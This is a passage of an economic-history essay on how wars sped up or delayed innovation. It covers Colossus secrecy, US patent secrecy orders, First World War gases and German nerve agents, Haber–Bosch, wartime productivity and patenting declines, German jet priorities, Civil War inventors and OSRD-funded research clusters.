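Military funding soon followed. Ruttan says the army was paying for about half of Bell's transistor work by 1953, while the National Research Council gives a defence share of about 25 per cent for the 1950s. Both could be right if the share fell later in the decade. Ruttan's claim that defence accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales in 1960 is more doubtful, since the whole government's share was 48 per cent according to official figures in Slomovic's study.

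Langlois agrees with Ruttan that purchases mattered more than research grants. He adds that private companies made all the major advances in transistors, though the military was among the customers they had in mind, and that government research support had little to do with the success of commercial computers. Slomovic considers whether government intervention produced the microelectronics industry only "a few years earlier" than it would otherwise have appeared, but thinks military and civilian demand became too entangled to separate.

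A delay of a few years also seems more likely than a decade for the ordinary business computer, given how soon IBM and Lyons found uses for one. Ruttan's estimate is more convincing for machines like those in SAGE. No airline or bank in 1950 would have paid for a network of computers that responded to events as they happened, and it is hard to say when one would have.

### The concealment of Colossus

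A military customer can also keep a technology secret. After the war the British government had most of the Colossus machines broken up, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders. The codebreaking agency kept two and used them until about 1960. The government released the first photographs in 1975 and the main technical report only in 2000. For three decades, most histories described ENIAC as the first large electronic computer.

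Flowers could not tell potential backers what he had built. By one account, he asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, and the bank refused because it did not believe the machine would work. The US Army, by contrast, showed ENIAC to reporters in February 1946 and helped to pay for a summer course on computer design that year. Wilkes attended the course before he built the Cambridge computer that Lyons copied, so Britain's first business computer descended from an American army project and owed little to Flowers's machine.

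Secrecy about Colossus cannot have held British scientists back by much, since Britain was running a stored program by 1948. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, started the computer project at Manchester, and Alan Turing, who had also worked at Bletchley Park, designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Both knew that electronics on that scale could be reliable, even if they could not say how they knew. Secrecy probably did more harm to companies and engineers outside this group, but nobody can know how many machines they might have built.

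### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

Patents give a better measure of the harm secrecy does. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret, with no right of appeal. An order stopped the patent, and an inventor who disclosed the idea risked prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. At the peak, orders covered between a quarter and a third of applications in the broad category that included radar, computers and communications. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

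Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing all secret patents with all open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that the secrecy orders ended on the same date. An application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. To measure later invention, he counted how often newer patents cited each patent as related earlier work. He then compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and filing year, and tested whether the difference in citations changed with the length of secrecy.

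Among companies without contracts from OSRD, the wartime research agency, longer secrecy meant less later invention. Relative to open patents of the same age and class, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. The difference appeared mainly in citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Inventors eventually returned to the ideas, but a round of improvements was missing.

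Companies with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without OSRD contracts. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from wartime patents. Almost none of the words from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as words from open patents.

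The Patent Office printed citations only from 1947, so the count misses earlier follow-on work, though a measure based on new words in patent titles gave similar results. The study also does not establish how much invention the country lost overall. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the total loss may have been modest.

### Why weapons work could continue

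Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later invention among OSRD contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they already had the government as a customer. A company outside the OSRD system could not license its secret invention or sell it openly, and its competitors could not build on an idea they had never seen.

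A weapons programme does not always need an open market. The navy's wartime codebreaking engineers moved to a private company in 1946 and delivered a secret computer to the navy in 1950. When most of the patent secrecy orders ended, fewer than 800 stayed in force, mainly on nuclear inventions, and government laboratories continued to design bombs. Secrecy can still slow weapons work if it keeps research groups apart, as it did with British radar, and it may deny ideas to an enemy. New words in the secret patents Gross studied spread much more widely in books after 1945, so the orders seem to have kept them out of print.

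Bell Laboratories feared that the military would classify the transistor and hinder its use in civilian products. It had paid for the research itself, so it could wait to tell the armed forces until a week before the public announcement in 1948. Bell then sold inexpensive licences and taught other companies how to make transistors. One of them, Texas Instruments, built the first integrated circuit in 1958 and later supplied chips for Minuteman II.

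## Chemical and biological weapons made from existing science

The poison gases of the First World War needed much less invention than the electronic computer. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme, told Allied investigators after the war that chemists had made and studied all the important agents before 1914. He also said that wartime research on them had made no systematic progress (Friedrich and James, *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, 2017). The dates when the agents were first made mostly support him, though he may have wanted his institute to look harmless. Gas is therefore a good test of whether war speeds up discovery or only deployment.

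### From chlorine to mustard gas

Before the First World War, waterworks used chlorine to disinfect water, and dye companies used phosgene to make colours. The German military had also secretly experimented with chemical weapons, without success. It returned to the idea in September 1914, when its advance into France failed and both sides began to dig trenches. Its first irritant shells and the tear gas grenades that French troops had used since August had almost no effect. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, then asked for something lethal. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed chlorine and suggested releasing it from cylinders, because the army was short of shells.

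On 22 April 1915, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine along about six kilometres of front near the Belgian town of Ypres. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000. The defenders panicked, but German commanders had doubted the weapon and had too few reserves nearby to break through.

The German army attacked with gas at Ypres only seven months after it returned to the idea of using it. Szöllösi-Janze (2017), in *The Scientist as Expert*, explains that German chemical plants needed little adaptation to make war gases. The dye companies also had idle factories, since the war had cut them off from most of their foreign customers. Britain had a much smaller chlorine industry and took five months to respond with its own gas attack.

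Germany first used phosgene against British troops in December 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, and introduced mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas blisters the skin and eyes as well as damaging the lungs, so a mask alone does not protect against it. Chemists had described it in the mid-nineteenth century. British chemists recovered unexploded shells and identified the contents within about three days by looking them up in a standard reference book. The Allies already had the science but needed about a year to build the factories, so France could not use mustard gas until the summer of 1918, and Britain could not use it until September.

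In 1917 Haber advised the high command that using mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies had their own.

By then Haber's institute in Berlin had fifty times its peacetime budget and employed about 1,500 people, including roughly 150 scientists and engineers. Wartime gas research did produce some new substances. A chemist at the institute made an irritant later called adamsite, and American researchers developed lewisite, a blistering agent that they hoped would be a decisive weapon, but neither affected the fighting.

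Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 soldiers killed by gas and 1.3 million injured, though these totals are uncertain. For France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the countries with the most dependable records, 1914-1918-online estimates 496,000 killed and wounded. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) points out that the gases also endangered the workers who made them, and counts of soldiers leave those workers out.

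Even the higher count is less than 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. By the end of the war, about half the shells Germany fired contained chemical agents, but both sides had masks and neither gained a lasting advantage. The combatants had turned industrial chemicals into weapons very quickly, but those weapons were not especially effective at killing soldiers.

### Ammonia for explosives

Haber had already made a far more important discovery in peacetime. In 1909 he developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and sold it to the chemical company BASF. Carl Bosch, an engineer there, turned it into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in 1913, mainly to make fertiliser.

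Ammonia can also be turned into nitric acid, which explosives manufacturers need. Germany had relied on nitrates from Chile for both fertiliser and explosives until the British blockade stopped the supply. The Haber–Bosch process was probably more important in keeping Germany fighting after 1915 than in preventing an immediate collapse. Many historians think the German army would have run out of munitions in 1915 without it, but that may be too strong. Germany had captured nitrate stocks in Belgium and had another, less efficient way to make nitrogen compounds, and BASF's huge second plant, at Leuna, was not fully operational until 1916 at the earliest.

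Making explosives used ammonia that farms needed for fertiliser. KIT's *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, a history from the Karlsruhe university where Haber did his early research, links the resulting fertiliser shortage to the deaths of roughly 800,000 Germans from malnutrition. But the blockade also stopped food imports, and the army took men and horses from the farms, so the fertiliser shortage can explain only part of that toll.

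The war led the German government to support a much faster expansion of Haber–Bosch production than fertiliser sales alone would have justified in 1914. The process was invented before the war, and farmers would have paid for more factories without it. The plants could make fertiliser again after the war.

### Nerve agents from pesticide research

Haber also found a civilian use for wartime gas research. His teams fumigated flour mills and grain stores to kill insects, and after the war he used pest control as cover for weapons research that the peace treaty had banned. The civilian work led to Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS later used to murder people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz and other camps.

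Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made the first nerve agent, tabun, on 23 December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. German rules required the company to tell the military about the discovery, according to the University of Bristol's *A Brief History of Nerve Agents*. Schrader and his colleagues found a second agent, sarin, in 1938, and army tests found it about ten times as toxic as tabun.

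Germany was at peace in 1936, but it was rearming. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) describes how chemical weapons became a high priority after the Nazis took power in 1933. The army built up three research centres that eventually employed more than 1,000 people. Because of rearmament, an army office was ready to take up Schrader's discovery, though rearmament had not caused it. In another country, a pesticide too poisonous to sell might not have been developed further.

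Germany then used wartime funding to build the factory. Tabun production began in 1942 at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, more than five years after the discovery. Concentration camp prisoners had to work in the most dangerous parts of the plant with too little protection, and many suffered severe injuries. Germany made over 10,000 tonnes of tabun. A third agent, soman, was discovered during the war, but not until 1944, which was too late for production.

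### Why the stockpiles stayed unused

Germany never used its nerve agents in battle, and no country used poison gas on a large scale in Europe during the Second World War, even though supplies were ample. Figures in *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, suggest that Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan together accumulated nearly 250,000 tons of chemical agents, about twice as much as all the armies used in the First World War.

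Gas would have been of little use to Germany in its early campaigns. The invasions of Poland, France and the Soviet Union depended on speed, and gas would have contaminated the ground ahead of the advancing troops and overloaded their supply lines. Its effects also varied greatly with the weather. In 1939 the German army did not have enough protective equipment for its soldiers.

Gas might have been more useful to Germany later in the war, when it was on the defensive, but by then Germany had lost control of the air. Churchill had warned in May 1942 that Britain would bomb German military targets with gas if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and in 1945 about 25 million Germans still had no gas mask. The Allies also feared gas attacks. British planners concluded in 1943 that gas would not be decisive against Germany, but that German gas could wreck the coming landings in Normandy.

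German officials also believed, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents. American publications had stopped mentioning some insecticide research because the United States was keeping DDT secret, but the Germans took this as a sign that the Americans had made the same discovery as Schrader. This mistake probably helped to prevent an attack, although other mistaken beliefs about the enemy had sped up the development of the atomic bomb and the V-2.

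Law and moral disgust are less convincing explanations for restraint in using these weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but several countries reserved the right to retaliate. Italy ratified it without reservation in 1928 and used gas in Ethiopia eight years later. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China, but in 1944 it withdrew chemical weapons from forward areas so that no local commander could provoke the United States by using them. Both countries used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it, which strongly suggests that fear of retaliation mattered most.

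That fear might not have prevented the use of gas through the end of the war. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, testified that Joseph Goebbels, Robert Ley and Martin Bormann wanted to use gas in the autumn of 1944, and that he diverted raw materials to stop them. Speer was on trial for his life and had reason to exaggerate his role. But SIPRI also records that Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on Britain after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The war had already made the weapon available, and whether it was used depended on a few people's decisions.

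### Biological weapons and fear of the enemy

Germany tried to infect its enemies' horses and other animals with anthrax and glanders during the First World War. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that these efforts apparently failed. Nineteenth-century bacteriologists had identified the microbes that cause both diseases, so governments again had the basic science long before they had a weapon.

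The effort to ban biological weapons may have encouraged one of the largest programmes. SIPRI writes that Japan's interest came at least partly from the attention European governments had given the subject at Geneva. A Japanese army major began experiments in Manchuria in the mid-1930s and had a staff of 3,000 within five years. He kept the work secret from the Emperor's advisers as well as from other countries.

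Britain, Canada and the United States started their own programmes largely because they feared a German one. Germany did little offensive work on biological weapons, but the fear persisted. In December 1943 the American military chiefs ordered preparations in case the new German V-weapons carried chemical or biological warheads, although Germany had already decided not to develop such warheads.

By 1945 these programmes had produced prototypes but no reliable battlefield weapon. SIPRI doubts that the technology of the time was useful for much beyond sabotage. Japan did attack Chinese troops and civilians with disease. SIPRI could treat this only as an allegation in 1971, but later historians accept it. Japanese researchers also killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Even with money, secrecy and no scruples, the Japanese programme could not solve the technical problems and give the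 army a practical weapon within a decade.

### How much time the wars saved

Chemists had chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas before the First World War, so the war did not speed up their discovery. Without the war, though, the gases might not have been used as weapons on a large scale for decades, since no army was preparing for large gas attacks in the summer of 1914.

The case of nerve agents is less clear. Their discovery did not depend on the fighting, and someone else would probably have found them fairly soon if Schrader had not. SIPRI classes both the German agents and the later, more toxic V-agents as chance discoveries, not the result of a search for weapons. The V-agents came from British insecticide research in the early 1950s. If nerve agents had first been discovered then, they would have come about fifteen years later than they did, but neither world war would explain the difference.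 The Second World War mainly led Germany to build the factory sooner, and it might have built one within a few years anyway if it had continued to rearm in peacetime.

In war, governments and scientists also allowed themselves to do things they had previously ruled out. In 1899 many governments had agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles to spread poison gas. Many German officers openly detested the idea of gas at first, and Haber later defended the Ypres attack partly by arguing that cylinders were not projectiles. After Germany used chlorine, the British government debated whether to do the same, and by the next month it had set up a committee on chemical weapons. The chemistry and much of the industry already existed in 1914, so the main things missing were the motive and the permission. Nerve agents and mustard gas also required new factories, which governments built for the wars.

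### Mustard agents as medicine

Mustard gas led to one of the first effective drugs for cancer. *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*, a medical review, credits chemical warfare with speeding up the search for such drugs. Edward Krumbhaar, an American medical officer, and his wife Helen studied soldiers gassed near Ypres in 1917 and found that mustard gas had depleted their bone marrow and shrunk their lymph nodes. A substance that destroys rapidly dividing blood cells might also destroy cancers of those cells, but few doctors followed up the idea. In 1931, two doctors in New York tried mustard gas on tumours, with limited results.

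The Second World War brought new funding for the subject. The pharmacologists Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman studied related compounds, called nitrogen mustards, at Yale under a government contract. In 1942 their team gave one to a patient with advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The tumours shrank quickly, but they grew back and the patient died. Because of military secrecy, the results were not published until 1946, and doctors then began to use nitrogen mustard widely.

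The war probably brought this drug forward by some years, but chemotherapy in general did not depend on it. In 1947 Sidney Farber, a doctor in Boston, began treating children with leukaemia using drugs that block the vitamin folic acid. Some of the children went into temporary remission. His approach came from research on vitamins, not poison gas.

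## What war stopped or delayed

Histories of wartime science mostly cover projects that governments chose to fund. Those governments also closed civilian factories, ended research programmes and moved engineers to more urgent work. Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, has tried to measure how much this harmed the American economy. He finds that American manufacturing was less efficient after the Second World War than before it, even though factories had produced more than 300,000 aircraft during the war.

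### Manufacturing productivity from 1941 to 1948

Field's measure is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. He calculates its growth as a remainder:

*TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth*

Total factor productivity (TFP) grows when output rises by more than added workers and machines would explain. Field (2025) reports in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that TFP in US manufacturing grew by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941 and fell by 1.40 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. These rates amount to a rise of about 44 per cent over the first period and a fall of about 9 per cent over the second. Capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, which should have added about two percentage points a year to output growth, but output per hour of work hardly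 rose.

Field chose 1941 and 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years, when factories mostly made ordinary goods at ordinary prices. The United States was already rearming in 1941, but by the attack on Pearl Harbor that December it had spent barely 5 per cent of what it would spend on the military between 1940 and the end of the war. Manufacturers had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build in that period, and there was almost no rationing.

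The decline looks steeper during the war itself. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, puts it at 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. These figures are less certain because the government controlled prices and was the only buyer of many products.

### The price of a bomber

To measure output, economists divide the money value of production by a price index. If the value doubles because prices have doubled, output has not changed. Field used consumer prices throughout. This is easy to defend for the cars and clothes of 1948 but harder for 1944, when roughly 40 per cent of manufacturing went into munitions.

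He explains the difficulty with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers. It starts with the B-24, and costs fall as workers gain experience. Production then stops while the factory changes its machine tools. The larger B-29 costs much more at first, but its cost also falls. Whether productivity is higher at the end than at the start depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, even though an observer at almost any point would see falling costs and conclude that productivity was rising.

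A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. It flew farther, carried more, and had a pressurised cabin and a computer-based system for aiming its guns. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen. If it was worth only two, they had risen by half, and statistics not adjusted for that rise would overstate the output of B-29s by half. Its worth could not be judged from market prices, because the government was the only customer.

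Wartime officials had no good answer either, and assumed that munitions prices were flat. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production cannot independently show that productivity rose. By 1944 more than half of the index came from hours worked, which statisticians had marked up on the assumption that productivity was rising.

### Why productivity fell

Field's main explanation is the sudden change in what factories made. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, compares it to Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while it refitted its production line, but it had sold a million Model As by February 1929. During the war, much of American industry made such a switch at the same time and then had to switch back within a few years.

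Shortages also held back production. Japan cut off most supplies of natural rubber, and the war disrupted oil shipments from the Gulf Coast to the north-east. Manufacturers hoarded materials, and production repeatedly stopped when supplies ran out.

Workers did become much faster at making particular weapons and ships, but most of what they learned applied to a single product that the country soon stopped making. The methods for mass-producing Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, had little use after 1945. This limits Ruttan's argument about military buyers, because civilians wanted cheaper chips but had little use for cheaper heavy bombers.

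### Objections to Field

Robert Gordon, another economist who has studied wartime production, remains sceptical. Peter Meyer suggested that the wartime workforce may have been less skilled because it included more women, teenagers and older people. Field replies that employers prized women for work such as assembling small parts, and that experienced men lost much of their advantage when the products were new to everyone.

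Meyer also noted that the value of a machine differs from the service it provides each year. Field thinks his own figures understate the growth in capital services. If so, TFP fell by even more than he estimated. But Field also counts government-owned plants, which added 32 per cent to manufacturing capital in 1948. Some of these were poorly suited to peacetime goods, so part of the fall in TFP may reflect investment in the wrong factories rather than a loss of technical knowledge.

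Rockoff accepts most of Field's argument but suggests that the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund them. He examined the patents of his father, a chemist at a small rubber company, who filed 0.8 successful applications a year from 1934 to 1941, only one in total between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender, and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff thinks the company's growth was probably the main reason for the later increase, so the case is weak evidence for his theory. Field answers that victory may also have made American leaders overconfident and contributed to the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Vietnam War.

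Field adds that his long-run conclusion would hold even if wartime factories had become more efficient, because so little of the learning was useful after the war. But he assumes that the rapid progress of the 1930s would have continued without the war, which nobody can verify.

Rockoff's findings concern manufacturing as a whole, so they do not show whether war sped up or delayed any single weapon. Productivity could fall across thousands of factories while a few laboratories made unusually fast progress. Rockoff names atomic energy as perhaps the most important exception to the general pattern.

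### Civilian and basic research

Patent data show a pattern similar to that of productivity. *War Mobilization and its Impact on Patenting in the United States* (Field, 2019) finds that the United States granted an average of 44,077 patents a year from 1930 to 1941 but only 27,132 from 1942 to 1948. The table compares yearly averages in several industries. The pre-war period is 1932–40 for all except aircraft and ships, which start in 1934 because their patenting had peaked in the early 1930s.

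| Industry | Before the war | 1941–48 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and engines | 232 | 225 | −3% |
| Ships | 73 | 73 | None |
| Chemicals | 3,260 | 2,976 | −9% |
| Instruments | 2,431 | 1,759 | −28% |
| Radio and television | 184 | 133 | −28% |
| Petroleum | 107 | 72 | −33% |
| Other machinery | 13,590 | 8,629 | −37% |
| Fabricated metals | 4,586 | 2,761 | −40% |
| Rubber and plastics | 1,852 | 1,116 | −40% |
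| Motor vehicles | 2,411 | 1,393 | −42% |

Aircraft accounted for about a quarter of American war spending, yet aircraft patents did not increase. Patents for aircraft and ships held steady, which also suggests that the Patent Office was still working normally. Secrecy orders can explain only a small part of the overall decline, because monthly applications fell by about 2,000 between April 1940 and August 1943, and the orders never covered more than 200 applications a month. They may explain more of the decline in radio, where they were common.

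The lost patents were not all trivial. Field cites a study that identified "breakthrough" patents as those whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. The number of these patents per person was high in the 1930s and collapsed during mobilisation.

Companies or the government stopped some of the research. General Electric ended all its research on civilian radio and television in May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war. Car companies did no design work on new models for thirty months, and the cars they sold for 1946 and 1947 differed little from those of 1941.

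Effort also shifted from basic research to development. In 1952 a presidential commission on raw materials relayed scientists' warning that, since 1940, the country had worked harder at using scientific knowledge than at adding to it. This fits OSRD's work, which mostly developed existing ideas.

### Germany's expectation of a short war

A government at war has little use for a weapon that will arrive after the fighting ends. Suppose a new engine needs three years of work. A government that expects a five-year war has good reason to fund it, but one that expects to win within a year does not. If it keeps expecting to win within a year, it can reject the engine in 1940, 1941 and 1942 and still be fighting without it in 1945.

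Germany nearly stopped developing the jet engine during the war. In February 1940 Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, ordered a halt to the work because he expected the war to be over by 1941. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering's Big Bungle*, only about 35 engineers stayed on it.

But officials do not seem to have applied the order strictly. *Merrerschmitt ME 262 Preview*, an excerpt from a book on the German jet fighter, says that three prototypes were ordered in March 1940 and that the number had grown to 20 by July. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, cites research showing that the German Air Ministry had been considerably interested in jets since 1939. Ernst Udet, who ran aircraft procurement, called himself the project's patron.

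Urgent demands from the front may have done as much harm as Göring's order. After Germany's heavy losses in the Battle of Britain, Messerschmitt suspended much of its experimental work, including the Me 262, so it could improve existing aircraft. Germany did not decide to mass-produce jet engines until May 1943, but it built almost 6,500 by the end of the war, compared with about 745 in Britain.

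Britain also put conventional engines first, though without a similar decree. Its aircraft ministry supported jets only as long as they did not interfere with other production. Budrass argues that British jet work gained momentum only after the first encounters with German jets.

Something similar happened to the German rocket programme. A priority list of July 1940 left it out, but after two weeks officials restored it by classing the missile as munitions in short supply. It dropped to third priority in September, and suppliers began to warn that they could not fulfil their contracts. By mid-October it had moved up again. In March 1941 the government gave development the highest priority and ranked the missile factory below it. Neufeld finds that some equipment arrived late, but the head of guidance reported that his engineers had met almost all their goals for 1940. The clearest delay was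 to a larger missile planned as the V-2's successor, which the army put on hold.

The effect of these restrictions seems to have depended on who defended each project. The army's commander-in-chief backed the rocket, and Udet backed the jet. Uranium research had no comparable supporter when the army gave it up in 1942 after a similar order.

Under short deadlines near the end of the war, Ernst Heinkel's company rushed the development of the He 162, a simple wooden jet fighter conceived only in September 1944, and tested it poorly. The historian Hermione Giffard argues that Germany had turned to jets partly because they were easier to produce than advanced piston engines when fuel, materials and labour were scarce. Budrass disputes much of this account. If Giffard is right, desperation helped to bring jets into service before they were reliable.

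### Inventors in the American Civil War

Khan's study of Civil War patents found that experienced inventors who switched to military work during the war had significantly less personal wealth in 1870 than other inventors, after allowing for their earlier wealth and other differences. Khan suggests that the average reward fell because so many people turned to weapons. Daniel Wesson, of the gunmakers Smith & Wesson, was a rare exception, whose wealth rose from $1,000 in 1860 to $350,000 in 1870.

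Many of those who switched to weapons were professionals with other valuable uses for their time, and they generally stopped working on weapons after the war. Khan therefore calls the shift a temporary misallocation of talent. The war also encouraged some medical invention. Patents for artificial limbs rose from 25 in the 1850s to 104 in the 1860s. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, find that both the Civil War and the First World War increased artificial limb patents relative to patents in other medical and mechanical fields.

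Field disagrees with Khan about whether the Civil War reduced invention overall. He compares averages and finds that the United States granted 3,156 patents a year from 1855 to 1860 and 4,162 a year from 1861 to 1865. Khan starts from 1860, after several years of rapid growth. Her starting point is better for estimating how many patents would have been granted in peacetime, because patenting had been growing by about 19 per cent a year. A wartime average could easily exceed the pre-war average and still fall below that trend. But growth that fast might not have lasted even in peacetime.

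Thomson (2008), in *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation*, finds much less disruption in the North. He studies firearms, shoemaking machinery and petroleum, and argues that wartime advances came largely from firms, inventors and places already active before the war. Firearms patents in his sample rose by 77 per cent between 1856–60 and 1861–65, but had risen by 170 per cent over the previous five years. The war sped up gun production more clearly than it changed gun design.

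Army contracts also helped shoemaking by giving the entrepreneur Gordon McKay money to improve a machine for stitching soles, at a time when Boston's shoe shipments had fallen by a third. Oil output rose from 200,000 barrels in 1860 to 3 million in 1862. The war may still have hurt the industry, because the North lost Southern customers who had bought almost a third of the country's lamp fuel. Invention clearly declined in some fields, and patents for clocks and woodworking fell to less than half their pre-war level.

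The size of the war effort helps reconcile Thomson's findings with Field's results for the 1940s. The Union army bought only about 7 per cent of Northern shoes, and about a tenth of wartime patents were related to the war. Field adds that manufacturers were already familiar with most of what the army bought, such as boots, blankets and tents. The Second World War took a much larger share of American industry and required products that many companies had never made. A war probably harms other technology more when it takes over more of the economy and changes more of what factories make.

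### Weapons that would come too late

Short deadlines can also delay dangerous technology. During the war, the United States put off the hydrogen bomb and advanced rockets, and Germany put off the V-2's successor, to work on weapons that seemed closer to completion.

But a distant weapon may depend on the one that takes priority. The Manhattan Project probably brought the hydrogen bomb forward overall, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb as its trigger. Many of the engineers who later built larger missiles likewise gained their training on the V-2. A distant weapon is more likely to lose time overall when it needs separate research, as the jet engine did while manufacturers were improving piston engines.

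A government's willingness to develop weapons that are far from ready depends partly on how the war is going. Germany restricted work on jets and rockets in 1940, when its leaders expected to win soon, and put far more into both after the war turned against it. Wealth also matters, since the United States could afford to gamble on the atomic bomb during the war and Britain could not.

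## Whether military research adds to innovation or only redirects it

By Field's figures, American productivity and patenting both fell during the Second World War, even though the government was paying for more research than ever. That research may have added to the work companies and universities would have done anyway, or replaced it. Economists have tried to find out which by comparing places, industries and periods that received a lot of military money with those that received little.

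### Crowding in and crowding out

Public money crowds out private research when companies do less research because the government is paying for it or has hired the people they needed. Suppose a country has 1,000 radio engineers, all employed. The army can hire 200 only by taking them from other employers. If it raises salaries to attract them, spending on research goes up while the amount of research stays the same. Universities can train more engineers over a decade, so crowding out should be worst when the money arrives suddenly, as it does in a war.

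Public money crowds in private research when it leads companies to spend more of their own money on research. A company that builds a laboratory for a military contract can later use it for civilian projects that would not have justified building it. Its engineers apply what they learned to other products, and rival companies pick up some of the ideas. A contract can also help a company that has trouble borrowing for research because lenders find the results hard to predict.

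Both effects can happen at once, and theory alone cannot settle which is larger.

### The places and fields that OSRD funded

Gross and Sampat studied what happened after the war to the places where OSRD had paid for research. They divided the United States into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from OSRD-funded work. They tracked patenting in all the clusters from 1930 to 1970.

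Before 1940, patenting grew at about the same rate in clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money as in those that received little. This suggests that the comparison is not misleading because of OSRD picking places that were already growing faster. Patenting rose sharply in the heavily funded clusters during the war, fell back when the contracts ended, and then rose for the next 25 years. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than unfunded ones, after allowing for pre-war differences.

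OSRD chose contractors for their ability to deliver quickly, not at random, and the long-run gains came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patenting in the 1930s. The effect was also strongest in electronics, which would have grown after 1945 in any case. However, the effect also appears when electronics clusters are compared only with one another, so the industry's general growth cannot fully explain it.

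As the funded clusters grew, new companies started up in them and existing ones moved in, and patenting became less dominated by a single firm. The growth did not come mainly from the wartime contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. It also did not depend on later government money, since it was about as large in clusters that received little. Gross and Sampat conclude that the war gave these places enough skilled people and companies to attract more. By 1980, employment in the related electrical industries was roughly 90 per cent higher in counties that had done OSRD research in those fields, though there are no matching pre-war figures.

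### Why local gains may not be national gains

A local comparison cannot show how much the whole country gained. Suppose two towns each produce 100 patents a year. The government funds research in one of them, and some inventors move there from the other. The funded town now produces 120 patents and the other 80. The funded town is 50 per cent ahead, but the two towns together still produce 200 patents, so the country has gained none.

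After the war, patenting declined in clusters with little OSRD funding, and Gross and Sampat suggest that some research may have moved to the heavily funded ones. They say that their local estimates measure the widening gap between places and cannot separate new activity from activity taken from elsewhere.

To measure the national effect, they compared patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France, field by field. By 1970, patenting in the fields with the most OSRD funding had grown over 50 per cent more in the United States than abroad. The fields with the least funding showed little difference, though by one measure American inventors may have lost a little ground to foreign ones. The war therefore seems to have shifted American invention towards electronics and communications for at least 25 years.

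Wartime damage in Europe is unlikely to explain this result. The method compares fields within each country, so damage that reduced all French patenting by the same proportion would cancel out. Britain also did a lot of wartime radar research, which probably makes the estimated American shift too small. But the method measures only changes in the mix of patents, so the estimate would be the same whether total American invention rose, fell or stayed the same.

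Artificial limbs are a smaller example of military demand changing what people invent. Clemens and Rogers found that limb patents rose relative to other patents in the Civil War and the First World War. To learn what the inventors were trying to achieve, they read 1,200 patents and trained a computer program to classify the rest. During the Civil War the government paid a low, fixed price for each limb, and inventors concentrated on making limbs more cheaply. In the First World War the contracts were more generous, and inventors showed less concern with cost. The terms of government contracts can therefore affect the kind of invention as well as the amount.

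### Defence budgets and private research

Comparing industries that receive more public money with those that receive less can also mislead, because governments may support industries that are in trouble, which makes the money look useless, or ones that are already doing well, which makes it look more effective than it is. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) deals with this by using changes in defence budgets, which usually depend more on wars, terrorism and elections than on the prospects of a particular industry.

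Their method relies on an instrument. In statistics, this is something that changes the suspected cause but should affect the outcome in no other way. Their instrument is a prediction of how much defence research money each industry will get:

*predicted defence research = industry's usual share × national defence research budget*

The United States increased its defence research budget after the attacks of September 2001. The formula predicts a large increase for aerospace, which always gets much of the money, and almost none for textiles. If private research in aerospace then grows more than the usual trends would suggest, the defence money is a likely reason. Few countries publish each industry's share of defence research money, so the economists estimated the shares from American and French figures.

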